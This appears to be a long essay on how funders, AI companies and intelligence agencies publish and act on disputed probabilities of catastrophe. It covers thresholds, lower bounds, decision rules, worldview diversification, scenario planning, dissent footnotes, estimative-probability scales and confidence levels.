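The Future Fund came closer than most organisations to publishing its thresholds. Its probability of existential catastrophe was 15%, with thresholds of 7% and 35%. Its probability of AGI by 2043 was 20%, with thresholds of 10% and 45%. For AGI by 2100, its probability was 60%, with a lower threshold of 30% and no upper one, presumably because even certainty that AGI would arrive this century would not have changed the fund's plans much.

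An outsider who sees only "15%" can't tell whether an argument for 10% would matter to the fund. The thresholds show that the fund would do roughly the same things at 10% as at 30%, so critics who favor 10% have little reason to argue with it about its grants. They also show how much evidence would change the plans. To move from 15% to 7%, the fund would have needed evidence about 2.3 times as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was. To move to 35%, it would have needed evidence about three times as likely if one was coming as if none was. One good argument might be enough for either move, so the fund's priorities were less secure than a single figure would make them look.

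Besides the $500,000 prizes for crossing a threshold, the fund offered $1.5 million for moving the 15% probability below 3% or above 75%. The probabilities were Beckstead's own, and he wanted to reward large changes partly because they would be easier to recognise. One commenter wanted the fund to reward smaller shifts in proportion to their size, since two essays might each move a probability halfway to a threshold and only the later one would win. Another replied that a shift a tenth as large is only about a hundredth as valuable. The commenter reasoned that it affects about a tenth as many decisions, and that getting each one right gains only about a tenth as much because those decisions were close calls.

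Setting a separate threshold for each question had a drawback, because the fund's decisions depended on the combined answers. If Beckstead's 15% also applied to AGI that arrived by 2043, the chance of AGI by then followed by a catastrophe was 15% of 20%, or 3%. An essay that lowered the 15% to 7% and left the 20% unchanged would have reduced the combined chance to 1.4% and won $500,000. An essay that lowered the 15% to 8% and the 20% to 12% would have reduced it further, to just under 1%, but reached neither threshold, so it could have won only a smaller prize at the fund's discretion.

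One commenter pointed out that the contest also seemed to exclude arguments that nobody can do much about the risk from AI. Such arguments could have mattered as much to the fund as arguments about the size of the risk, since halving the share of a risk that grants can remove lowers their value as much as halving the risk itself. Another commenter thought it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views rather than on work that would persuade many people. As a partial check on the fund's judgment, Beckstead had arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries. The panel could recommend prizes for any that the fund had wrongly passed over.

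Entries were due by 23 December 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying the prizes would very probably never be paid. So nobody found out whether an essay could have pushed one of the numbers past its threshold, or whether the fund would then have moved its money.

### "At least 10%"

If a decision depends only on whether a probability is above some threshold, an organisation can publish just a minimum estimate. Open Philanthropy did this in 2016, when it was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He was estimating the chance of AI that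 changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, not the chance that it would cause a catastrophe.

Karnofsky needed only a minimum probability, and whether the true number was 12% or 60% made less difference. He concluded that it was appropriate to "act as though" the chance was at least 10%, which describes a basis for decisions more than a belief about the date. AI would probably have remained one of the funder's focus areas without this view, but the view was important for giving AI as high a priority as planned.

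A minimum also suits evidence that is lopsided or hard to share. Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers, because most respondents had probably answered off the cuff, and relied more on long conversations with three young researchers who were also friends. They had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI, and the list did not seem especially long. The combined views of the people working on the list pointed to 10% or more. Karnofsky admitted that outsiders couldn't check these conversations and did not expect the post to be highly convincing. "At least 10%" is easier to defend on such evidence than a best estimate of, say, 25%.

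People may choose 10% merely because it sounds modest and nobody can prove it is too high. Karnofsky had previously argued against investing on that basis, and tried to show that this case was different by naming developments that deserved 5% or less over the same 20 years, such as meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat. Karnofsky also described what would have led to a lower number for AI, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. An organisation that publishes a minimum should do the same, so that readers can tell whether the figure reflects a judgement or only a reluctance to say zero.

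Rob Bensinger criticised the post in 2021. He accepted that a lower bound is easier to argue for and is enough to justify an organisation's planned actions. But readers never learn the actual estimates, and they anchor on the lowest number the organisation considers reasonable. If several organisations do this, each for understandable reasons, the public gets a badly skewed picture of what the people studying the subject believe.

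For example, one participant in the same online discussion listed Karnofsky's post among several sources that supposedly put the risk from AI at about 3%. Karnofsky had given no figure for the risk, and had said explicitly in the post that he was not discussing risks. The participant had treated Karnofsky's minimum probability for a different event as a low estimate of the risk.

Carlsmith, whose report had prompted the discussion, replied that organisations can also mislead people by choosing high numbers to be cautious, and that they should keep their best guesses separate from decisions about what to prepare for. A lower bound doesn't always make an event seem unlikely. In experiments with climate forecasts, people who read that an event had "over" a certain chance tended to think of reasons why it might happen, while those who read "under" thought of reasons why it might not. The word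 "over" could also suggest that the chance was rising. So someone who reads "at least 10%" may remember a low number but still get the impression that the danger is growing.

A minimum such as "at least 10%" is useful only for decisions whose threshold is below it. A government that would restrict AI development if the probability was above 30% learns almost nothing from it, and a funder that wants to justify not acting needs an upper bound. Minimums are also hard to score. If a forecaster says "at least 10%" about a hundred events and 60 of them happen, the forecaster was right but not very helpful. Open Philanthropy later made its claim slightly easier to interpret by adding a date, restating it as a chance of at least 10% by 2036.

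Most of these problems are easy to solve. The organisation can explain that it is stating only a minimum because the decision requires no more, and add how far above that minimum the staff's estimates go. In the running example, it could write that all four staff put the risk above 5%, which is enough to justify the project, and that two of them put it at 50%.

### Acting on a set of probabilities

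A threshold helps less when some staff probabilities are above it and others below. An organisation that keeps all the probabilities as a set, instead of pooling them, then needs a rule for choosing what to do.

The institution could act only when an option is better according to every probability in the set. By this unanimity rule, the four staff should fund the project that halves the risk. The rule doesn't settle whether to fund the project that removes a tenth, because the colleague at 6% thinks it is a waste of money and the others don't. The outcome then depends on the default. If the default is not to spend, the least worried person can veto new projects. But if the project is already running and continues by default, the more worried staff can veto stopping it.

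Another rule judges each option by its worst case, the lowest expected value that any probability in the set gives it, and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. This always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on what the organisation counts. If the organisation considering the project that removes a tenth of the risk counts all the losses to society, the worst case is the 50% estimate. The expected loss is then $20 million without the project and $19 million with it, including its cost, so the organisation should fund it. If the organisation counts only what its own grant achieves, the worst case is the 6% estimate, under which it would spend $1 million to prevent $240,000 in expected losses, so it should not fund the project. Both are natural readings of "prepare for the worst", so a funder that adopts the rule has to specify which it means.

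The worst-case rule can also be too cautious. Brian Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives the example of an urn that contains only black and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone considers every proportion possible, the worst case for a bet on black is that there are no black balls. Under the rule, that person should refuse to pay anything for the bet, whether the prize is $1 billion or $1. Refusing seems reasonable when the prize is $1 billion but excessive when it is $1.

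The obvious remedy is to shrink the set of probabilities, but evidence alone may not rule out the extreme possibilities, so somebody has to decide which ones to ignore. Hill gives the example of someone who draws a ball from an urn a million times, replacing it each time. If half the draws are black, they strictly rule out only an urn that is all black or all white. A person who keeps every possibility consistent with the evidence would still put the chance of drawing black anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, discusses a related problem called "inertia", in which people who use sets of probabilities fail to use reliable and relevant information.

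Hill, a decision theorist at the business school HEC Paris, proposes to let that choice depend on the stakes. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) had earlier set out the rule that the more important a decision is, the more confidence a belief needs before it can play a role. Instead of one set of probabilities, the decision maker has several nested sets. The smallest contains only the most credible probabilities and is good enough for minor decisions. Larger sets add less credible probabilities, so fewer claims hold across the whole set, but the decision maker can be more confident in those that do. For important decisions, the decision maker uses a larger set and applies the unanimity rule or the worst-case rule to it.

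Karnofsky's two minimums fit this pattern. A funder that was fairly confident of "at least 10%" and highly confident of "at least 1%" could rely on the 10% figure for ordinary grants, but only on the 1% figure when deciding whether to commit most of its money.

Hill compares the sets to a scientific community, with the leading scientists at the centre, then all full professors, then everyone who does research. In the running example, the smallest set could run from 35% to 50%, covering three of the four staff, and the larger one from 6% to 50%. If the organisation judges each grant by its worst-case benefit, it would make a small grant with a threshold of 25%, because the smallest set goes no lower than 35%. It would turn down a programme a hundred times as large with the same threshold, because the larger set goes down to 6%. The organisation would have to treat related grants as a single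 decision, since otherwise a manager could get the programme approved by splitting it into a hundred small grants.

The approach usefully separates what people believe from how cautious they are. In one of Hill's examples, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs about an urn and are each considering a billion-dollar bet. Ann insists on allowing for any proportion of black balls, while Bob is content to assume it is between 25% and 75%. They differ only in how willing they are to rely on shaky beliefs when so much is at stake. In an institution, the research staff could supply the sets, and the board could decide how much confidence each kind of decision requires. If the staff gave only a single range, the board couldn't tell whether it was wide because the evidence was poor or because the staff were cautious.

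The staff would only have to rank their claims by confidence, without putting numbers on that confidence. For example, they could say they are surer that the risk is above 5% than that it is above 25%. *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* (Hill, 2019) applies the approach to how the IPCC and the US Defense Intelligence Agency report confidence in their judgements.

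Critics of such rules argue that they cause trouble when people make a series of decisions, because a plan that looks best at the start may no longer look best halfway through. Hill acknowledges this long-standing debate but thinks the difficulty of giving precise probabilities under severe uncertainty is the bigger problem. A more practical worry for catastrophic risks is that the rule "require more confidence when the stakes are high" leaves open which belief needs the confidence. With the same stakes, the rule could therefore support opposite policies. A company could demand strong evidence of danger before it delays a powerful AI system, or strong evidence of safety before it releases one.

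### Dividing a budget among worldviews

Unlike many other institutions, a funder can split its money so that each side of a disagreement gets some. Open Philanthropy adopted this approach in 2016 and calls it worldview diversification. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification (2016)* defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. Worldviews combine opinions about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, with opinions about values and how to handle uncertainty.

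Karnofsky's main example was about chickens. A leading malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100, whereas campaigns against battery cages could give a hen the equivalent of a year of life for about one cent. If a hen's year matters as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar, and if hens don't matter, they do none. Averaging these views would send all the money to the campaigns rather than split it, because even a 1% chance that hens matter as much as people makes the campaigns 100 times as good on average. Enormous estimates of what is at stake in an existential catastrophe can direct a whole budget to one cause in the same way.

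One argument for splitting the money is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that in many causes, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose a funder is choosing among ten worldviews and has enough money to give each one share. The best achieves five units of good with one share, and each of the others achieves one. Giving one share to each would achieve 14 units, compared with ten if the best received all ten shares. The argument fails if one worldview is hundreds of times better than the rest, as may be the case with the hens.

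Karnofsky's other main argument was about fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will end up rich might agree that whoever does should spend some of the money on what the others care about. If giving one cause ten times as much only doubles what it achieves, the rich person loses at most about half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others gain a great deal.

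Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, the funder's current account of the policy, relies most on the claim that some values can't be measured on a common scale. It names four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. The funder divides money among them mainly by how credible it finds each one overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

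Splitting the budget appeals to staff who disagree about the odds of catastrophe because they don't have to agree on a number. The people who worry most about AI can spend one part, and their colleagues can spend the rest. But part of the justification for splitting is that the views can't be compared, and that doesn't apply when people disagree only about a probability. They have a common scale, so they could pool their estimates and compare projects directly. Diminishing returns may still be a reason to spread the money, but the funder should then give that as the reason.

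The main objection is that fixed shares waste opportunities to trade. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that moving money from one cause to another one year and back the next can leave both better off. Suppose an AI safety team and an animal welfare team get $100 million a year each. The AI team's grants achieve two units per million dollars this year and one next year, and the animal team's grants achieve the reverse. With fixed budgets, each team achieves 300 units over the two years. If the animal team lends the AI team $20 million this year and gets it back next year, each achieves 320.

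Sempere suggests letting the worldview teams trade funding or agree on a fixed exchange rate between their goals. A fixed rate would make the funder's decisions consistent, but it would also be the common scale that the funder says doesn't exist. The rate would probably depend on how much money each team started with, and someone has to set those initial shares. If the funder bases them on how credible each worldview seems, the staff may repeat their argument about the odds of catastrophe as an argument about budget percentages.

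### Planning for several scenarios

Many decisions can't be split like a budget. If an AI company's staff put the danger of a model at 65%, the company can't respond by releasing 35% of it. But it can look for plans that make sense whichever staff members are right.

Anthropic took this approach in a March 2023 statement of its views on AI safety, which described three kinds of scenario without giving a probability for any of them. In the optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely enough to make advanced AI safe, and the main dangers are problems such as deliberate misuse. In the intermediate ones, a catastrophe is a real possibility, but people can prevent it with a lot of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic ones, making very advanced AI safe is essentially impossible, and nobody should build it.

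Anthropic then argued that research into better ways to make AI systems safe, and to find out how safe they are, would be useful in all three scenarios. If the optimists are right, this work helps developers build good systems and show that they are safe. If the problem is hard but solvable, it may prevent a catastrophe. If the problem is unsolvable, the failure of the safety methods would be a warning, and the tests would help Anthropic convince others to stop. Colleagues with very different estimates could all support this programme.

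In an online discussion of the statement, one of the company's founders declined to give an official probability distribution. The founder thought staff views averaged out to something like an even spread over the possibilities, with little evidence so far to favour any of them. In the founder's view, individual colleagues ranged from very pessimistic to optimistic. Readers learned more about opinion inside the company from this comment than from the statement, though it was one person's impression.

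Scenario planning can't settle choices that are good in one scenario and terrible in another. Anthropic's most important choice was to build increasingly capable AI systems itself. It argued that it needed them for its safety research, which is a good reason if the safety problem is solvable. If it isn't, building them brings the danger closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing loses nine units in the pessimistic scenarios and gains one in the others. Continuing is then worthwhile only if the pessimistic scenarios have a probability below 10%. A company that continues is acting as if they do, whether or not it publishes a number. An even spread over the three kinds of scenario would give the pessimistic ones about 33%.

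Anthropic could answer that it can continue for now and stop if the evidence turns bad, but this works only if the evidence arrives in time. The company warned in its statement that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that it should assume it could be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had good evidence to the contrary. It did not specify which findings would make it stop. Colleagues who disagree about the odds could try to agree in advance on a list of such findings, and outsiders could then check whether the company kept to it.

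## Agreed texts, recorded dissent and confidence levels

An organisation that has to publish its reasons as well as a number needs its members to agree on wording. US intelligence agencies have done this since 1950 in National Intelligence Estimates, the government's most authoritative written judgements on national security. Much like a funder's staff, the people who write them disagree about how likely an event is, have patchy evidence, and serve readers who want one document. They have tried percentages, standard words for probabilities, confidence ratings, and footnotes for dissent.

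### From request to approval

A senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee can ask for an estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, can also start one itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes what happens after the director approves the request. An officer of the National Intelligence Council writes terms of reference, which set out the questions, the schedule and who will draft each part. The officer then sends them to the agencies for comment, so the agencies can object to a badly worded question before anyone answers it, a chance Bensinger's respondents never had. A lead drafter then writes the estimate, sometimes with analysts from several agencies. The National Intelligence Council reviews the draft, and experts at each agency comment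 on it.

Representatives of the agencies then meet and go through the text line by line. According to the Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates*, they also assign a confidence level to each key judgement, in consultation with their agencies. The confidence levels are therefore negotiated as much as the wording is. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources, and the heads of all the agencies approve the final version. The process can take from two weeks to more than a year.

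By law, an estimate includes the "alternate views" of individual agencies whenever the council considers this appropriate. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that the conclusions are the director's official position, but the director doesn't have to believe them. William Casey, who oversaw the agencies in the 1980s, more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and gave policymakers his own view separately. Unlike the Future Fund's 15%, the institution's position was therefore separate from one man's credence.

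Insiders disagree about whether the effort is worthwhile. John McLaughlin, who ran the process for a time, told the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 that negotiation waters down judgements. An internal CIA review in 2004 found that estimates rarely contain new analysis, since the drafters are usually summarising their own earlier work. Other officials told the commission that drafting exposes and clarifies disagreements. Both sides may be right, because participants can learn exactly where they differ and still send their readers a sentence that nobody objected to.

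### Taking a footnote

An agency that can't accept the majority's wording "takes" a footnote, and others may join it. Carlin, in *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote*, describes the custom from experience as a division chief in the State Department's intelligence bureau. Other agencies consider a footnote bad manners. Their analysts often don't mind taking one, but their superiors lose their nerve, and an agency with doubts may stay silent, hoping the State Department will object first. The bureau probably takes proportionally more footnotes than any other agency.

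Carlin adds that space is short, so many footnotes state only that the evidence is insufficient and offer no alternative. Carlin also hints that drafters sometimes change the main text at the last minute to make a footnote look pointless and force the dissenters to withdraw it. Carlin was writing humorously, and the State Department's bureau has an obvious interest in defending dissent. But the incentives are plausible, so a lack of footnotes is weak evidence of agreement. If four agencies doubt a judgement and each has an independent 30% chance of speaking up, there is about a one-in-four chance that none of them will object.

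Footnotes also record disagreement between agencies more readily than disagreement within them. Suppose 60% of the analysts at every agency favour one answer and 40% favour another. If each agency adopts its majority's view, the estimate will be unanimous. A company that collects one position from each department would lose the minority view in the same way.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In the autumn of 2002, Congress was about to vote on authorising war against Iraq, and senators asked for an estimate of the country's weapons programmes. US intelligence agencies produced it in less than a month. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and that it was developing unmanned aircraft "probably intended to deliver biological warfare agents". After the invasion, American experts searched the country and found no evidence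 of an active programme.

Two dissents became well known, and both were closer to the truth than the main text. The Council on Foreign Relations describes them as footnotes. The State Department's bureau wrote that there wasn't enough evidence to conclude that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In particular, it doubted most agencies' view that a large order of aluminium tubes was meant for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Air Force's intelligence director thought delivering biological agents was an unlikely mission for the aircraft.

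The Air Force presumably knew more about aircraft than most of the agencies that outvoted it. A commission that reported on the failure in 2005 warned that, in cases like this, vague language could hide the dissenting agency's greater expertise. A reader who sees one agency disagree with many will naturally trust the majority, so an organisation that records a dissent should also record what the dissenter knows about the subject.

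Footnotes could not have prevented the whole failure, because the agencies shared many of their mistakes. According to the Congressional Research Service, all of them agreed that Iraq was determined to rebuild its weapons programmes and had made some progress. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports. It blamed groupthink and "layering", in which analysts built on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward. If three judgements each have an 80% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are right, the chance that all three are right is about 51%, but an analyst who treats the first two as facts will report 80%.

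After this, the agencies made the check on sources mandatory, and agency heads now have to submit formal assessments of the sources behind the main judgements. The director's office also promised to highlight differences between agencies and explain the reasons for them. In the 2007 estimate on Iran, for instance, the differing assessments appeared in the body of the document. Explaining the reasons is probably the more useful change, since a policymaker can do little if told only that one agency disagrees.

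### Sherman Kent's table

Vague wording is a harder problem than missing footnotes, because it can keep people from noticing that they disagree. In 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who soon afterwards became head of the board that produced the estimates, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

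Kent's remedy was to give each phrase a number, and *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces his table. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50% and "probably not" 30%, both give or take 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. Of the four Open Philanthropy staff, the two who answered 50% would have written "chances about even", the one at 35% "probably not" and the one at 6% "almost certainly not". They could hardly have signed the same sentence without noticing that their estimates differed.

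The table had gaps, with no phrase for a 15% chance, but its main weakness was that nobody had to use it. Kent called colleagues who wanted defined terms "mathematicians" and those who didn't "poets". Military analysts adopted the table most willingly, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed it inside the cover of its estimates. By the early 1980s, a senior officer who had reread Kent's article thought the poets were winning again.

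### The trial of percentages in 1976

The DIA went further in January 1976 and put percentages into some of its reports. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained repeatedly about phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director that May, later recalled thinking that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

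Analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgement was right, and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial, the agency asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, partly because they made the information seem more credible, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. Because only 17% replied, the readers who cared most about the change may have been overrepresented. The agency still dropped the letters in July and began to put percentages on all the major judgements in one of its main report series.

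This continued until at least August 1977 and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for why it stopped, but the departure of its supporters seems to have mattered most. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. A 1977 study interviewed 97 producers and readers of intelligence and found that they were mostly content with words such as "probably", even though they knew that readers interpreted them differently. None of them mentioned the experiments with numbers as an example to follow.

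Some analysts also feared that percentages would make a hunch look more precise than it was. This is a fair worry about "37%", but an analyst can write "about 35%" or "between 30% and 40%", and a vague word is no better supported by the evidence. A more damaging problem was that the agency didn't consistently track whether its judgements came true, as one of the analysts involved later acknowledged. Readers therefore had to take the percentages on trust, and analysts couldn't learn from their mistakes. Open Philanthropy found that its most confident predictions about grants often failed, and it could discover this only because staff had written down numbers and somebody had scored them.

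### Directive 203

The current rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). Analysts have to choose their terms for likelihood from a seven-band scale.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
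| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive also requires analysts to explain where their uncertainty comes from, say how their judgements have changed since earlier reports, and tell readers about significant differences between agencies. Analysts should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Amendments up to June 2023 added annual training and reorganised the office that hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure, but they did not change the scale.

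On this scale, the pooled figures for the Open Philanthropy staff, from 22% to 42.5%, are all "unlikely", so a team that only needs a word can stop arguing about pooling formulas. But the funder in the earlier example had to know whether the risk was above 25%, and could not tell that from the word "unlikely".

The scale is least useful for rare catastrophes. A 1% chance and a 4% chance get the same term, although a precaution might be worth four times as much at 4% as at 1%. An analyst who followed the directive would describe the 3% chance of extinction that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament as "remote" or "almost no chance", and many readers would take that as a reason to ignore it. The scale has no term for probabilities below 1%, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%. Other organisations also define the same terms differently, as the IPCC does with "likely". An organisation that publishes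 on existential risk would do better to print the number, with or without a term beside it.

Some common phrases are not on the scale. For years the National Intelligence Council explained in its estimates that "might" meant it was unable to assess the likelihood, while "we cannot rule out" meant an unlikely event with consequences serious enough to mention. Few readers would guess the difference. A divided team can easily agree to write "we cannot rule out an existential catastrophe" because it is compatible with almost any estimate, but readers learn almost nothing from it for the same reason.

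### Probability and confidence

Two judgements can give the same probability but deserve different confidence levels, because one is better founded. Suppose you have flipped one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. You have never flipped a second coin, and you consider all its possible biases equally likely. Your probability of heads on the next flip is 50% for both coins, but you have good grounds for it only with the first. If each coin then lands heads three times in a row, your probability barely changes for the tested coin but rises to 80% for the untested one.

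A single bet on the next flip is worth the same with either coin. The difference between them matters if you can wait or investigate first, because a few flips of the untested coin could change your estimate. A funder with a poorly founded estimate of 30% may therefore want to pay for research before committing, while one with a well-founded 30% can decide now.

However, probability and confidence are not fully independent. A National Intelligence University paper from around 2019, released by ODNI (2024), illustrates this with two imaginary countries. An analyst could write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it would make no sense to write with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty about an invasion. The factors that determine the confidence level, such as the quality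 of the sources, should already have affected the probability.

The paper describes years of confusion over confidence levels. Agencies mostly accepted three levels, "high", "moderate" and "low", but disagreed about the criteria. They all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Two agencies could therefore agree about the evidence and still choose different levels. Most reports seemed to end up at "moderate" by default. Sentences that combined a likelihood with a confidence level also puzzled senior readers, and since 2015 the directive has required analysts to put the two in separate sentences. The paper reports that this hadn't ended the confusion, and treats replacing confidence levels altogether as an option.

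The separate sentences are still a good idea for other institutions. Anthropic, for example, could have replaced its August 2026 rating of "low" with one sentence giving its best estimate and another saying how much that estimate might change, and why.

### When "low confidence" hides a disagreement

Suppose four analysts all put the probability of an event at 60% because they have hardly any evidence. In another team, which has a lot of evidence but disagrees about how to interpret it, two analysts say 95% and two say 25%. Both teams average 60%, and both might report with low confidence that the event is likely. The first team needs more evidence, but more of the same kind may not help the second, which needs to find out why its members disagree.

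The National Intelligence Council's definition of low confidence refers to questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated information and to problems with sources. It doesn't mention disagreement, but an agency whose analysts disagree still has to choose a label, and "low" is the natural one.

The agencies' judgements on the origin of COVID-19 show how little a confidence label can convey. Reason magazine reports that in 2021 four agencies favoured a natural origin, meaning infection from an animal, one favoured a laboratory leak, and three couldn't say. The four had low confidence, and the FBI, which favoured a leak, had moderate confidence. The Department of Energy joined the FBI in favouring a leak in 2023 and the CIA did so in January 2025, both with low confidence.

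So agencies attached the same label to opposite conclusions, which they can do without contradiction if the evidence is thin. Two agencies that put the probability of a leak at 45% and 55% hardly disagree, but a tally would count them on opposite sides, just as it would if they put it at 10% and 90% and disagreed profoundly. Readers could have distinguished these cases if the agencies had published their probabilities.

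There may also have been disagreement inside the agencies. In May 2026 James Erdman, a CIA officer who had worked on an official investigation into the virus's origins, testified to a Senate committee. According to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*, he said that eight of ten CIA analysts who re-examined the question in 2022 and 2023 had leaned towards a leak. He said that managers sent the draft back with a new report that supposedly contradicted it, and that six of the team's seven technical specialists still favoured a leak afterwards. Managers then allegedly replaced the conclusion with a sentence beginning "We may never precisely know". If this account is right, the CIA's officially undecided position hid the fact that a clear majority of these analysts favoured a leak.

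Erdman also claimed that the National Intelligence Council had settled its own position by a vote, in which five of six officials favoured a natural origin, and that investigators found no other record of the reasoning. The vote count does not show how sure each official was. If the five had each put a natural origin at 55% and the sixth at 5%, the average would have been 47%, which favours a leak. Readers who saw only "low confidence" could not have known about the vote or the probabilities behind it.

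There are reasons to be cautious about these allegations, which come from one witness. The CIA called the hearing "dishonest political theater". Erdman co-founded a group that campaigned against vaccine mandates, and acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a plan to cover anything up. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy organisation that has sued the agencies for records. Managers are entitled to send a draft back when new information arrives, and without the documents outsiders can't tell whether they did so for good reasons.

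In June 2026 the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released some of the records. Her office's announcement, ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, treated a laboratory origin as established and gave no probability or confidence level. It also accused Anthony Fauci, a former government health official, of influencing the assessments, though he has denied wrongdoing. Even U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* described the announcement as going further than the documents appeared to show. The South Asian Herald's *Gabbard Releases Declassified COVID Origin Files Reigniting Lab Leak Debate* reports that the agencies have issued no new joint judgement. A reader looking for the official position could therefore find a director's assertion and divided agency views, but no agreed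 text.

The argument over records continued into November. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reported a retired officer's claim that intelligence reports on COVID's origins had remained readable after redaction, which would weaken ODNI's case for withholding more of them. Secrecy makes agreed texts much harder to judge, because outsiders see the compromise without the evidence or the drafts.

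A procedure for dissent does little good if the analysts with doubts don't feel safe to object or don't take part. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that firings and withdrawn security clearances are leading intelligence staff to keep quiet. The CIA has also been reluctant to lend staff to the National Intelligence Council, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026).

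### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts, but the writers had the final say over the content. The IPCC's summaries for policymakers need line-by-line approval from governments, but this report did not.

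The report gives no collective probability of catastrophe. It describes a range of expert opinion on the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. Some experts consider this implausible, while others think it likely enough, given how severe it would be, to deserve serious attention. The report sets out the evidence on both sides, including what current systems can and can't do, so readers can follow the reasons for the disagreement. The main strength of a jointly written text is that it can explain these reasons, which a list of percentages can't do.

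But describing a disagreement as between some experts and others leaves out who they are and how many hold each view, whereas the estimate on Iraq at least named the State Department and the Air Force as dissenters. A reader can't tell whether a tenth or half of the contributors are sceptics, or whether "likely enough" means 1% or 30%. The writers had good reasons to avoid a number, since an average of estimates from 100 people chosen partly by governments would have been hard to interpret and would have dominated the news coverage. They could still have asked the contributors for anonymous estimates and published the distribution in an appendix, as the organisers of the 2026 summit did for their attendees.

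### Drafting a text for a small team

The four Open Philanthropy staff could write a joint statement in an afternoon. The order in which they work matters more than the statement's format. Each person should write down a probability before anyone starts drafting, because they could easily mistake agreement on a phrase such as "serious possibility" for agreement on the risk. They can then write the parts they all accept, such as which experiments are relevant and what they found.

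In its conclusion, the group might write that three members put the risk between 35% and 50% and one puts it at 6%. It could add in a separate sentence that the evidence is thin and that two members hadn't thought about the question much or recently. This is about as long as "we judge with low confidence that a catastrophe is unlikely", and far more useful to readers.

The colleague at 6% should write the dissenting paragraph personally and have enough room to explain what the others have got wrong. It would help if the team always asked whoever is furthest from the majority for such a paragraph, so that writing one didn't seem rude. The others can reply, but if they then change the main text, the dissenter should have a chance to revise the objection first.

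## How donors and policymakers respond

A divided team can't control how readers interpret what it publishes. If three colleagues put a risk between 35% and 50% and a fourth puts it at 6%, a donor might average the numbers, side with whoever sounds most sensible, or conclude that nobody knows anything. Researchers have tested how people react to probabilities, ranges and expert disagreement, mostly by asking what they would do in hypothetical situations. The experience of several American presidents shows how leaders respond to such estimates when making real decisions.

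### Words and numbers

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed among themselves that the plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues report that Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the phrase, expected readers to take it as "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

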